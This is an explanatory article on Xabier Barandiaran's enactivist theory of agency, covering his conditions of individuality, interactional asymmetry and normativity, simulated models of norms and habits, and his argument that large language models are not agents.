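# Xabier Barandiaran on agency, autonomy and large language models

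## Who is Xabier Barandiaran, and what does he count as an agent?

Xabier E. Barandiaran is a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, in San Sebastián, who asks what a system must be like to act on its own behalf. He is a research associate professor there through Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, whose profile *Xabier E. Barandiaran* lists his field as the philosophy of mind and of the biological, cognitive and social sciences. He earned his doctorate at the same university in 2008 with a thesis on the autonomy of cognitive agents, and also worked in a centre for computational neuroscience and robotics at the University of Sussex. In *About Xabier Barandiaran* he calls himself a "situated and embodied philosopher", meaning that he works alongside scientists and draws his concepts from that contact. Most of his writing is about agency and the norms behind it. He has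 also co-written work on large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text), the effect of generative AI on people's own intentions, and democratic control of digital infrastructure.

In AI, "agent" usually means a program that takes a series of steps toward a goal without much supervision. Barandiaran uses the word in a much stricter sense, which comes from thinking about cells.

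### Enactivism and autonomous organization

Barandiaran works within enactivism, the view that mind arises from a living or self-sustaining system's active interaction with its environment, not from processing internal representations. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched the approach in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*. Enactivists start from the loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Varela, Thompson and Rosch were arguing against a standard picture in cognitive science, in which the senses deliver input, the mind computes a plan and the body carries it out.

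Some enactivists stop there. Others, including Barandiaran, add that the loop must belong to a self, and they explain the self through autonomy, in the literal Greek sense of making one's own law. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, report that Thompson contrasts a living cell, which behaves as a self-determining unit, with a bank machine, which people control from outside.

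On this view, the cell's autonomy comes from how its processes are organized. An autonomous organization is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, so that each would run down if cut off from the rest. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes a simplified example, a protocell (a simple precursor of living cells) with three internal chemicals. Chemical A turns into B and a waste product. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food from outside to make two units of A, and the cycle starts again. The membrane molecules assemble around the chemicals, holding them together and limiting how fast food comes in. If B yields membrane molecules too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cycle can replace it, and the cell bursts or disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down.

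Barandiaran does not consider a tornado an agent because it has no control over the conditions it depends on. A tornado sustains its own pattern for a while and affects its surroundings, but it cannot counteract changes in temperature or pressure, and it disappears when they occur.

### What earlier definitions left out

Xabier Barandiaran defined agency in a 2009 paper, *Defining Agency*, written with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde while he and Di Paolo were at Sussex. The paper opens with cases that the usual talk of agents could not settle. One is whether a small wheeled robot is an agent just because it can move around an arena. Others are a protocell pumping ions through its membrane, a bird gliding on the wind, and the tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease.

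Many definitions of an agent existed at the time. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes defined it as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser reviewed many such definitions and added that the system must pursue its own agenda over time.

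Barandiaran and colleagues object that most of these definitions are incomplete because they rely on undefined terms. To apply Russell and Norvig's test to a thermostat, we must already know whether its metal strip perceives and whether its heater acts, and anyone who knew what acting is would already know most of what an agent is. This matters little to an engineer, because the textbook definition sorts programs well enough by their inputs and outputs, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether agents really are a different kind of system.

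The authors reduce the older definitions to a description they expect nobody to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. It follows that the system must be distinct from its environment (individuality), that it must be the one doing the thing (interactional asymmetry), and that there must be some norm by which what it does can succeed or fail (normativity). They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together suffice for a minimal kind of agency. Their argument for sufficiency is fairly thin. They find it very difficult to conceive of something that meets all three and is not an agent.

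### Individuality and the regress argument

An observer can treat any collection of things as a single thing. A table, a pen and a lamp make up "the workplace" because someone finds that grouping useful. The parts of a clock are physically joined, but what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. The authors think robots usually count as individuals only in these ways. Their parts are joined, and a designer judges the whole by how well it performs.

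They offer a regress argument against this kind of identity. Suppose an agent owes its identity to an observer who separates it from its surroundings. The observer is also an agent, so another observer has to separate it from its own surroundings, and so on without end. An entity that marks itself off, as the philosopher Hans Jonas thought organisms do, avoids this regress. The authors conclude that an agent must define its own identity.

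The regress shows only that not every agent can receive its identity from another agent. A single self-defining observer is enough to end the chain, and she could then draw boundaries around as many robots as she liked. Jonas's view of artefacts fits this reading, since he held that they get their identity from living beings, whose identity is their own. The regress leaves open whether something that gets its identity from another can be an agent, which is the point in dispute.

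One can also deny that the regress is a problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, adopt the 2009 conditions but split normativity into having goals and adapting to them. They argue that each condition holds only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about where the boundary lies, which variables matter and what counts as a goal. For individuality, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. They also cite a learning algorithm running on a neural network, where the boundary could include every layer and the random number generator, or only the last few layers. Someone who accepts this has little reason to worry about an endless series of observers, since velocity is also relative to a frame and doesn't need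 such a series to make sense.

Still, these examples show that several boundaries can be plausible, not that none is better than the others. Barandiaran would say that a thermostat or a learning algorithm has only a borrowed identity. Abel and colleagues do not work through the harder case of a living cell, whose processes might supply a boundary of their own. Any defence of self-defined individuality therefore needs a criterion that picks out the boundary, and the formal definition below contains one.

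Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, distinguish this from another regress, about what starts an act. A cause that arises inside the system can end that regress, provided the system already has a boundary. They think asymmetry is the condition relevant to this second regress.

### Interactional asymmetry

Any system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and physically the exchange runs both ways. Barandiaran and colleagues find counterexamples to two precise versions of the idea that an agent is the side that causes what happens.

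One way to distinguish what a system does from what happens to it is to ask whether the system supplies the energy. A cell supplies the energy when it pumps ions against a gradient, but not when it bursts from osmotic pressure. This test works for cells but fails for gliding birds. The wind supplies nearly all the energy that carries the bird, and the bird moves its wings only slightly, yet gliding toward a target is surely something the bird does.

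The other approach is statistical and looks for changes inside the system that reliably precede and predict changes outside it. The available measures depend on assumptions about the data, such as that its statistical properties stay constant over time, which often fail in complex systems. Even when the assumptions hold, it can be hard to distinguish an action from an accident. Suppose one person dives off a cliff into the ocean and another falls. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second at the edge, so a statistical measure would need a large sample of nearly identical jumps to find the difference.

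What the bird and the diver have in common is that they alter the terms on which outside forces act on them. The authors call this modulation and write it as follows:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),   with p part of Q
```

*S* is the state of the diver (posture, muscle tension) and *E* the state of the surroundings. The functions *F* and *G* give the rates at which *S* and *E* change, and each function depends on both states. So far the description is symmetrical. *Q* stands for all the conditions and constraints under which the two interact, such as gravity, the strength of the diver's legs and the solid ground underfoot. The parameter *p* is the part of *Q* that the diver can change, here the contact with the ground. *H* links the diver's state to a change in *p*, written Δ*p*. In this example, a sequence of muscle movements ends the contact, and free fall begins.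 *T* is the interval in which this happens. After the jump, the first two lines again describe everything, under new conditions.

The asymmetry is in the third line, which has *S* but no *E* on the right-hand side. If the rock crumbles and tips someone over the edge, *p* changes in much the same way, but the change does not come from that person's state. The subscript *T* matters because agents need only be able to modulate systematically and repeatedly, not all the time. In extreme cases, all they can do is halt an interaction. Context also matters, since the same muscle movements would produce a hop two metres back from the edge. *H* appears in the formula as a function of *S* alone, which leaves this dependence on *Q* implicit.

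In their conclusion, the authors concede that this account is incomplete, because the modeller often chooses what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable. Someone could treat the diver's contact with the ground as another variable, with its own equation. The third line would then merge into the first two, and the asymmetry would disappear. Their partial answer is that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are non-holonomic, meaning that no integration turns them into a fixed relation among the variables. This preserves the asymmetry in some cases, but it is not a general rule for telling parameters from variables.

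This seems to be the most serious gap in the 2009 paper. Abel and colleagues raise the same problem, drawing on work by Zachary Kenton and others on finding agents in causal models. They argue that two plausible choices of variables can give opposite answers about whether a model contains an agent. If so, the individuality condition, which was supposed to work without an observer, depends on the person who writes the equations. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest some repairs, such as comparing the complexity of the system's internal mechanisms with that of the interaction. They expect real progress to require tying asymmetry to norms.

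### Normativity and five test cases

Barandiaran and his co-authors require an agent to have a norm, a standard that its actions can meet or fail to meet. We don't call a Parkinson's tremor an action, even though the person is a clear individual and the source of the movement, because the person has no standard that the movement is meant to meet. Planets don't satisfy the requirement either, because they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also come from the system itself, so an observer's judgment that a robot has done well is not enough.

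The paper applies the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, membrane included | No: the cell's organization does not drive the osmosis | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
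| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: the body drives the movement | No: the movement answers to no internal norm | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the kitten's temperature stays within viable bounds | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes: the swimming serves self-maintenance | Yes |

The cell and the kitten both receive something good without bringing it about, while the body produces the tremor without benefiting from it. No row fails on individuality alone, because the authors treat individuality as a precondition. Without a system, there is nothing to be the source of a movement or to fail at it. The table classifies interactions rather than creatures, so the kitten that gets a "no" here would presumably get a "yes" when it crawls toward its mother.

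Barandiaran's standard example of an agent is a bacterium. It swims by rotating its flagella, and it moves overall toward higher concentrations of food by changing how often they switch direction. The swimming depends on its metabolism, which depends on the food. The bacterium senses only a single chemical intensity that rises and falls, and it cannot tell that it is moving through space. Agency of this kind therefore requires no map, belief or plan.

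In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to LLMs and conclude that LLMs do not meet them. The paper treats the bacterium as a widely accepted case of agency, though some biologists would disagree. *Biological agency*, a critique of recent work that finds agency in all organisms, argues that current biology does not support the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. The 2009 definition is fairly safe from this criticism because it describes a type of mechanism. Barandiaran's more recent position, that agency emerges from physical and chemical processes but cannot be reduced to mechanistic terms, is more vulnerable to it.

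### The formal definition

The three conditions help one to recognize an agent. The authors also want what they call a generative definition, a description of an organization that would produce those three features. In its short form, an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment, by norms that its own conditions of survival set. ("Coupling" is their word for an ongoing two-way interaction.) The full version has two parts. Relative to a given coupling C with an environment E, a system S is an agent if and only if:

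1. S is an open autonomous system in E. That is:
   - 1.1. Among a set of processes, S stands out as a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down or die out in isolation.
   - 1.2. E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - 1.3. S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which in turn depend on E.
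2. S modulates C adaptively. That is:
   - 2.1. S brings about a change in the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - 2.2. The change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

Individuality follows from clause 1.1, the criterion that the regress argument lacked. We can find the boundary of a bacterium by tracing which processes depend on one another. Sugar in the water feeds this network of processes, but it would be there without the bacterium, so it falls outside the boundary.

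The words about running down matter because even simple machines can have a circular organization. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that a thermostat forms a closed loop with the air of the house it heats, and they argue that a physically built Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can satisfy the classical enactivist criteria of closure and self-determination. Enactivists reply that an autonomous system must also be precarious, meaning that it tends to fall apart unless it keeps acting. A thermostat switched off in spring works again in autumn, but a cell would not survive being shut down for months. Villalobos and Dewhurst suggest that a precarious Turing machine might also be possible, in which case the requirement would exclude ordinary machines but not all machines.

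Clause 1.1 may also draw the agent's boundary in surprising places. A beaver's dam decays without the beaver, and the beaver depends on the dam, so a literal reading of the clause seems to make the dam part of the agent. The authors leave open whether environmental features that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it. They ask the same about tools, a question that also applies to Bohr's stick.

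Normativity comes from precariousness together with clause 1.3. Because the network can fall apart, some conditions are good for it and others bad, and its processes have to do certain things for it to continue. Asymmetry comes from part 2, since the changes in the coupling depend on S and help maintain it.

That last step is open to question, because clause 2.2 requires only that the change *help* to maintain the system, and a change can help by luck. Suppose a spasm jerks someone's hand away from a flame. The movement depends on the person and protects their body, so it seems to satisfy part 2, although no norm guided it. The opposite problem arises when a bacterium swims toward something useless. The swim doesn't help to maintain the bacterium, so it seems to fail the clause, yet normativity was supposed to leave room for failure. Interpreting the clause as a condition on what a system's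 modulations *tend* to do would resolve both cases. It would also fit the authors' remark that the bacterium's swimming raises the food concentration statistically, over time. They acknowledge the underlying difficulty in their conclusion, where they ask how a system can be sensitive to its own norms when those norms arise from the organization as a whole, and whether a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism should count.

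Ohmura and colleagues report a broader complaint from Simon McGregor, who argued in 2016 that the definition is hard to put into mathematics. McGregor preferred to interpret systems from outside, using Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as having beliefs and goals where that helps to predict its behaviour. Barandiaran and his 2009 co-authors would have to accept part of this complaint. They want a definition that one could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables, to identify the system and its norms and determine whether it is an agent. They say that their own definition is not yet complete.

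They conclude from the definition that a loop between sensors and motors is not enough for agency, and that a system that only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimizing a function that someone else has fixed, should not count as a model of an agent. The definition does not require an agent to be alive. It refers to processes without saying that they must be chemical, and the authors mention patterns of brain activity and social habits as other candidates.

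## Where do an agent's norms come from, and must an agent be alive?

In Barandiaran's view, an agent has norms because it is precarious. A cell decays all the time, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. With enough food, it can rebuild itself as fast as it decays. The cell's own reactions determine how much food is enough, so nobody outside the cell has to set the standard.

The main rival to Barandiaran's account, developed by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, bases norms on evolutionary history. A heart ought to pump because natural selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped. Barandiaran and Tiago Rama, a philosopher at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, argue in their 2025 preprint *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that a heart ought to pump because the rest of the body depends on it now. The two accounts seem to have different implications for a protocell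 newly made in a lab. It has no norms on Millikan's account because it has no history of selection, but it could still do badly by Barandiaran's standard.

David Hume pointed out that facts alone don't show how things ought to be. A cell needs food to survive, but that doesn't show that it ought to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, follow Kant in answering that norms come from the conditions that make the system possible. This seems to give only a conditional standard, on which a cell must find food if it is to go on existing. That is enough to distinguish success from failure without relying on an observer's judgment, but it doesn't show that the cell's existence is worth anything. Hans Jonas's stronger claim, that a metabolism has its own existence as a goal, needs a further argument.

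### Failure that can be reversed

In the 1950s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described survival in terms of "essential variables", such as temperature or hydration, which an organism must keep within limits. Many later modellers treated these limits as the boundary of a viable region, beyond which the organism dies. Barandiaran and Egbert object that this makes the norm all-or-nothing. If crossing the boundary means death, no living thing has ever failed to meet the norm, yet a starving animal is clearly doing badly and may still recover.

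Ezequiel Di Paolo had partly dealt with this in 2005 by defining an adaptive system as one that detects when it is heading toward the limits of its viability and acts to reverse direction. But his definition applies only when the system is "sufficiently close" to a limit, and he didn't specify how close that is. Modellers had also tended either to set the limits by hand and study behaviour, or to derive the limits from chemistry and leave behaviour out.

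Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert, an artificial-life researcher then at Sussex, tried to do both in one simulation. Their simulated cell has a very simple metabolism:

```
d[A]/dt = −0.45[A]³/6 + [F][A]²/2 − [A]
```

*[A]* is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the metabolism, and *[F]* is the concentration of food. The middle term is growth, in which two units of A and one of F become three units of A. The first term is the reverse reaction, and the last is decay.

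Growth depends on the square of *[A]*, so a cell with little A makes new A very slowly, and decay wins. When *[F]* stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with *[A]* above about 1.76 settles at 7.57, and a cell that starts below 1.76 dies. When *[F]* stays below about 1.1, every cell dies, however much A it has. These thresholds follow from the reactions, and nobody drew them in. They divide the living states into three regions:

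- **Viable:** the cell will survive if the food level stays as it is.
- **Precarious:** the cell is alive but will die unless the food level rises.
- **Terminal:** the cell is alive, but the food level inside it cannot rise fast enough to save it, for example because the membrane lets in only so much.

"Precarious" has a narrower meaning here than in Barandiaran's other work. A cell in the viable region doesn't need its surroundings to change, but it is still precarious in his general sense because it has to keep its metabolism running.

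A cell in the precarious region is failing but can still recover, and the paper uses this region to define degrees of failure. For each point in the region, it calculates the smallest steady increase in *[F]* that would return the cell to viability in time, and it calls the resulting map the normative field. The required increase is small for a cell with plenty of A, which has time to spare, and large for a cell that is short of both A and food. It is zero in the viable region.

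Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the cell's situation correlates positively with this field, and goes against the norm if the correlation is negative. One can also measure how closely the behaviour matches the field's magnitude, since a cell may move in the right direction but too slowly.

### One cell's way back to safety

The simulated cell moves roughly as the bacterium *E. coli* does. It compares the current food level with the level a moment earlier, with some random error. If the level seems to have held or risen, the cell keeps going. Otherwise, it turns in a random direction. One cell in the paper starts in the precarious region and moves toward the food, then wanders away before turning back and reaching the viable region. It leaves that region once, then returns and stays. The authors count both detours as mistakes, and the cell survives them.

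We can follow the numbers in a simpler version of the model, in which the cell heads straight for the food. The food level peaks at 2, and the cell slows as it approaches the peak, so *[F]* rises at a rate of 0.2 × *[F]* × ln(2/*[F]*). The equations come from the paper, but the starting values below are illustrative.

| Time | Food level [F] | Cell's [A] | [A] needed to survive at that food level |
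|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.81 | No amount is enough |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 2.78 | 2.38 |

If the cell stayed where it started, it would die. As it moves, its metabolism keeps shrinking for a while, but the threshold falls faster. Just after time 1 the cell crosses into the viable region, and *[A]* begins to grow.

A cell that starts in the same place with an *[A]* of 1.5 takes the same route and dies. Its *[A]* drops below 1.09 before time 1, which is too little to survive on even at the peak. On the paper's account, this cell would still be following its norm, because it moves toward food throughout. The adaptive region contains the states from which the cell's behaviour can save it, and the futile region contains those from which it can't.

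The model's weakness is that the cell doesn't respond to its own condition. It would move the same way whether its *[A]* was 2 or 12, and it does well only because more food is always good for it. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge this and ask whether a system that follows its norms blindly is really an agent. They also say that norms have no causal effect of their own. The normative field describes what would happen to the cell under different conditions, and is not a mechanism inside it.

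Their remedy is to make movement depend on *[A]* as well, so that the state of the cell's metabolism affects how it searches. They note that experiments had recently confirmed this kind of movement in many species of bacteria. They concede in a footnote that the simulated cell arguably fails the other two conditions for agency, because a single reaction is too little to make an individual and the food outside fully determines how the cell moves.

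A related difficulty is how separate the regulating mechanism should be. In a 2008 paper, Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires not only a metabolism but also a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the system. Yet in their 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues say that regulation must not belong to a subsystem that acts as a central controller and follows a fixed norm. These requirements are compatible if the regulatory subsystem can vary independently but still responds to how the whole system is doing. The simulated cell's movement can vary independently, but it does not respond to how the cell is doing.

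### Habits that sustain themselves

An animal with a nervous system does many things that make little immediate difference to its metabolism. Barandiaran thinks such behaviour can form a self-maintaining organization of its own, which he calls sensorimotor autonomy. Its basic unit is the habit, which Woolford and Egbert (2022) define as a precarious structure of activity that sustains itself by recreating the conditions for its own performance. Someone who walks the same route every day strengthens the brain connections that make the walk automatic, and may also wear a path into the grass, but both fade if the walks stop.

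Varela had extended the idea of autonomy to the nervous system, which he treated as a network closed on itself. In "Autonomy and Enactivism", a 2017 article in the journal *Topoi*, Barandiaran argues for placing autonomy at the level of behaviour, where the loop also includes the body and the environment. This fits better with the enactivist claim that mind arises through interaction.

A single habit is not yet an agent, and Barandiaran and Rama say that it resembles a parasite more than a subject. To make up an agent, habits must form a network in which they depend on one another, an idea that Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran set out in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). They hold that each habit a person exercises can help or harm the viability of the whole network, much as food and temperature affect a cell. For example, a violinist's posture, bowing and daily practice support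 one another. A change in posture that doesn't harm her health could still harm her playing and, over time, the life she has organized around it.

Barandiaran and Rama also try to explain goals with this network. An attractor is a state toward which a system tends, and they describe goals as temporary attractors that disappear once the agent reaches them. Each goal serves a larger one, up to the maintenance of the whole network. A common approach in dynamical systems theory treats a goal simply as an attractor, but they point out that if a goal is wherever a system ends up, the system can never fail, and the main goal of every organism is to die.

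On their account, goal-directed behaviour has to start in relation to a goal and adjust to disturbances and obstacles. Success should lead to something else, and failure should have consequences, such as another attempt, a different method, or a switch to another goal that serves the same larger purpose. A washing machine stuck on one programme meets none of these conditions.

Their test case is a mistake that Jean Piaget found in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An infant repeatedly finds a toy that an experimenter has hidden at place A, then watches the experimenter hide it at place B. After a few seconds' delay, the infant still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the more recent memory of the toy at B. In some studies, infants did better when they searched standing up instead of sitting, which suggests that posture is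 part of the habit.

The case is a good example of an error by a standard unrelated to survival. It is weaker evidence that the standard comes from a self-maintaining network, because the infant's interest in the toy would explain the mistake just as well. The paper's evidence about obstacles had to come from other experiments, and its authors found little record of what infants do immediately after reaching for the wrong place.

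### Must an agent be alive?

If habits can give rise to norms, metabolism isn't their only possible source. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. It is sufficient because a living system that has to regulate its surroundings to survive meets their definition. A non-living agent would need an organization whose continued existence depended on whether its actions benefited or harmed it. It would also have to generate its own norms and correct itself when it strayed from them.

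Ordinary robots don't meet these requirements. In his 2025 paper on emergence, Barandiaran distinguishes structures that physical forces hold together, such as crystals, from structures that last only while energy flows through them, such as the convection cells that form in a heated liquid. A robot's body is like a crystal in this respect, since it stays intact when the battery runs out. Robots also depend on people to design and maintain them. This doesn't rule out something precarious developing in the way a robot behaves.

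Egbert (2018) examined this possibility in a simulation. *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* applied the 2009 definition to a simple robot with a controller that he and Barandiaran had developed earlier, the "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium". Roughly, the controller records how the robot's sensor and motor values change and steers the robot through similar changes when a similar situation recurs. Patterns strengthen with repetition and weaken with disuse. The candidate for agency is therefore a pattern of behaviour, and the robot's body is only part of what supports it.

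Egbert argues that some of these patterns are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The difficulty is how asymmetry and normativity fit together. A pattern might change its interaction with the environment and benefit from the change without responding to its own condition, as the simulated cell did. Egbert therefore compares the patterns with two kinds of bacterial movement, one that depends on the state of the metabolism and one that doesn't.

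Woolford and Egbert report Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese's criticism that models of this type are too minimal, and that artificial agents need to develop increasingly complex networks of habits. Also, the patterns fade only because a programmer wrote a rule for it, and someone could save them and restore them later. A cell's decay is not optional in this way. The simulation supports the claim that the definition can apply to something without a metabolism, but it doesn't settle whether this kind of precariousness is enough.

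### Aims that run against survival

Self-maintenance seems to explain why an organism looks for food, but not why people go on hunger strike. It also has trouble explaining why people who are safe and well fed still have plenty of aims. In the 2013 model, for example, the normative field is zero in the viable region, so a cell that is doing well has nothing it ought to do.

Barandiaran replies that a person maintains more than their survival. In the 2009 paper, he and his co-authors say that norms for behaviour can also come from the need to preserve habits, coherence and psychological stability. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass and leaves to find some. Water would have quenched the guest's thirst, but the drink also matters to their sense of who they are. Smoking fits this account too, because the habit can sustain itself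 while it damages the body. It may also conflict with the smoker's other habits.

This works well for aims that harm the body while leaving a person's way of life intact, but less well for aims that end both. A hunger striker who dies loses her habits along with her metabolism, so maintaining her network of habits can't justify continuing the strike until death. The 2009 paper allows that an agent may respond to a tension that doesn't threaten it directly, but only because resolving the tension helps avert more direct threats later.

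Barandiaran could say that an action should be judged by whether it fits who the person is now, not by how long that identity lasts. The striker would then be right to continue because giving up would betray her commitments. But this replaces self-maintenance with coherence, which is much harder to measure. We can calculate how far the simulated cell is from safety, but nobody has a comparable equation for a person's identity. Barandiaran and Rama also allow that one person may have several partial identities, such as teacher and parent, but give no rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

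## Are large language models agents, and what follows for their risks?

Barandiaran and Lola S. Almendros argue that LLMs are not agents in the sense of the 2009 definition, however well they perform. They made this argument in *Transforming Agency* (2024, revised March 2026). They examine how an LLM works instead of its test scores because they think a system's organization determines what kind of thing it is. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI has disclosed little about its later models, but Barandiaran and Almendros hold that the basic design has stayed the same.

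### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token of the input into a list of 12,288 numbers, with similar lists for words that have related uses, and passes these lists through 96 blocks of calculation. Each block relates the tokens to one another (a step called attention) and then transforms the result. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

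The calculation depends on 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given the words "Elephants don't play", an untrained network might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. The training text continues with "chess", completing the title of a well-known paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The training program measures how far the network's probabilities were from the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these corrections, developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, or on scores from another model. Then they fix the weights, and nothing the model reads or writes afterwards changes them.

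Barandiaran and Almendros compare the finished model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. To build what the industry calls an agent, developers supply the equivalent of the notes by adding memory files, prompts that make the model plan and check its work, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes other LLMs to work with.

### Does an LLM meet the three conditions?

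The authors admit that it is hard to say what counts as "the system" with an LLM. It could be the stored weights, the running model (the weights together with the text they are processing), or a whole agent system with its memory and tools. The verdicts apply better to some of these than to others.

They hold that an LLM fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and it does nothing to produce or sustain itself. This is plainly true of the weights, a file that stays the same when nobody uses it. The running model is a closer case, since each token depends on earlier ones and influences later ones. But nothing decays when it stops, and anyone can restart it from the same text. An agent system may go further and rewrite its own memory files, but those files would also survive if the system stopped. The 2009 definition instead requires processes that would run down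 in isolation.

The authors add that an LLM's own activity doesn't directly affect it. This is true of a finished model but not of one in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, another program or a person scores them, and the scores are used to change the model's weights. The authors describe this method, including the version behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but leave it out of their discussion of individuality. Reinforcement learning would not be enough to meet the individuality condition, because developers choose the scores and keep the process going. Still, a system that kept learning while in use would need a new assessment.

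On normativity, the authors argue that nothing is at stake for an LLM and that its goals come from outside. As evidence, they point out that LLMs can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when someone asks, but don't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, because reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, often correct themselves along the way. The authors also note that developers now build self-evaluation into such models.

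The outside origin of the goals doesn't settle the matter either. A violinist learns her standards from teachers, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an autonomous agent can make external norms its own. The standards become hers because her network of habits, which would fade without practice, depends on them. An LLM's trained tendencies don't fade from disuse, and a bad answer doesn't harm the model. This difference is the better argument for the verdict, and it applies to the weights, the running model and the agent system. Even if developers shut down an agent system because of poor results, they can restart it later from its files.

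Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. They call an LLM fundamentally reactive, because a prompt starts it and it then runs passively to an output. They also say that it has no internal state, and suggest testing this by asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. A basic chatbot has nowhere to store the number, so no number exists until it writes one.

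The claim about internal state is correct for the weights, which never change. It is only partly correct for the running model, because the text so far records what the model has done. The software also saves intermediate results to avoid processing the whole text again, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The claim is false for an agent system, since its memory files can last from one session to the next and influence what it does. If the files count as outside the model, the claim is about the model and not the agent system.

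Barandiaran and Almendros concede some of this. They say that an LLM can change the conditions that shape its later output, because its output becomes part of its input, and that memory and tools increase this effect. They still consider the asymmetry condition only partly met, because the system has no norms of its own to guide the changes. The 2009 paper used a looser standard, under which a Parkinson's tremor counted as asymmetrical although no norm guided it. By that standard, an agent system that reads its notes and opens a new website seems to meet the condition fully, since its own state changes what input it will receive. It would still not be an agent, because it fails the other two conditions.

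### The library that talks

If LLMs aren't agents, their ability to write a summary or debug a program needs another explanation. The authors distinguish operations from actions. A machine carries out operations, whose end state is a goal only in the sense that someone interprets it as one, while an agent carries out actions with goals of its own. They use "task" for anything that a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action.

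An LLM can perform so many tasks because people wrote its training texts for a purpose. The steps of a recipe lead to a dish, for example, and those of a proof to a theorem. A model that has learned to continue such texts produces output with the same kind of order, which Barandiaran and Almendros call purpose-structured. Later training makes the output purpose-bounded, meaning that it mostly stays within what people would recognize as sensible. These bounds are statistical, so the model can exceed them.

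Barandiaran and Almendros call this kind of machine an interlocutor automaton, and they describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". "Automaton" means that the machine runs without supervision but can't define its own identity or norms. "Interlocutor" means both that it can take part in a conversation and that it stands between its users and the written record it was trained on.

Users still have a real experience of conversation, which the authors explain through enactivist work on social life. On this view, talking to someone is more like dancing than like working out what the other person thinks. Each remark is half of an exchange and anticipates a reply, as a question does. People can supply the other half themselves, as when they imagine arguing with an absent friend. A chatbot provides the replies, and the user supplies only the sense that somebody means them. This seems a plausible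 account of why chatbots are engaging, but it gives no independent reason to think that a chatbot isn't an agent, because people would complete the exchange in the same way with a partner who was one.

The account is meant to replace two popular descriptions of LLMs. One is "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 to suggest that LLMs stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that neurons can also be described as probabilistic, so we can't infer what the whole can do from a description of its parts. They also argue that a simple table of word frequencies couldn't do what an LLM does, because no collection of text would be large enough to fill it. They add that the comparison is unfair to parrots, which are living agents that adapt to their surroundings.

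The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". For him, an agent only needs to be able to do something without outside control. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse the phrase and call LLMs collective intelligence without agency. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since Floridi requires much less of an agent than they do and could agree that LLMs don't maintain themselves. The rest is about the source of the intelligence, which Barandiaran and Almendros locate in the millions of people who wrote the training texts, rated the answers and built the shared resources, such as Wikipedia, that LLMs depend on.

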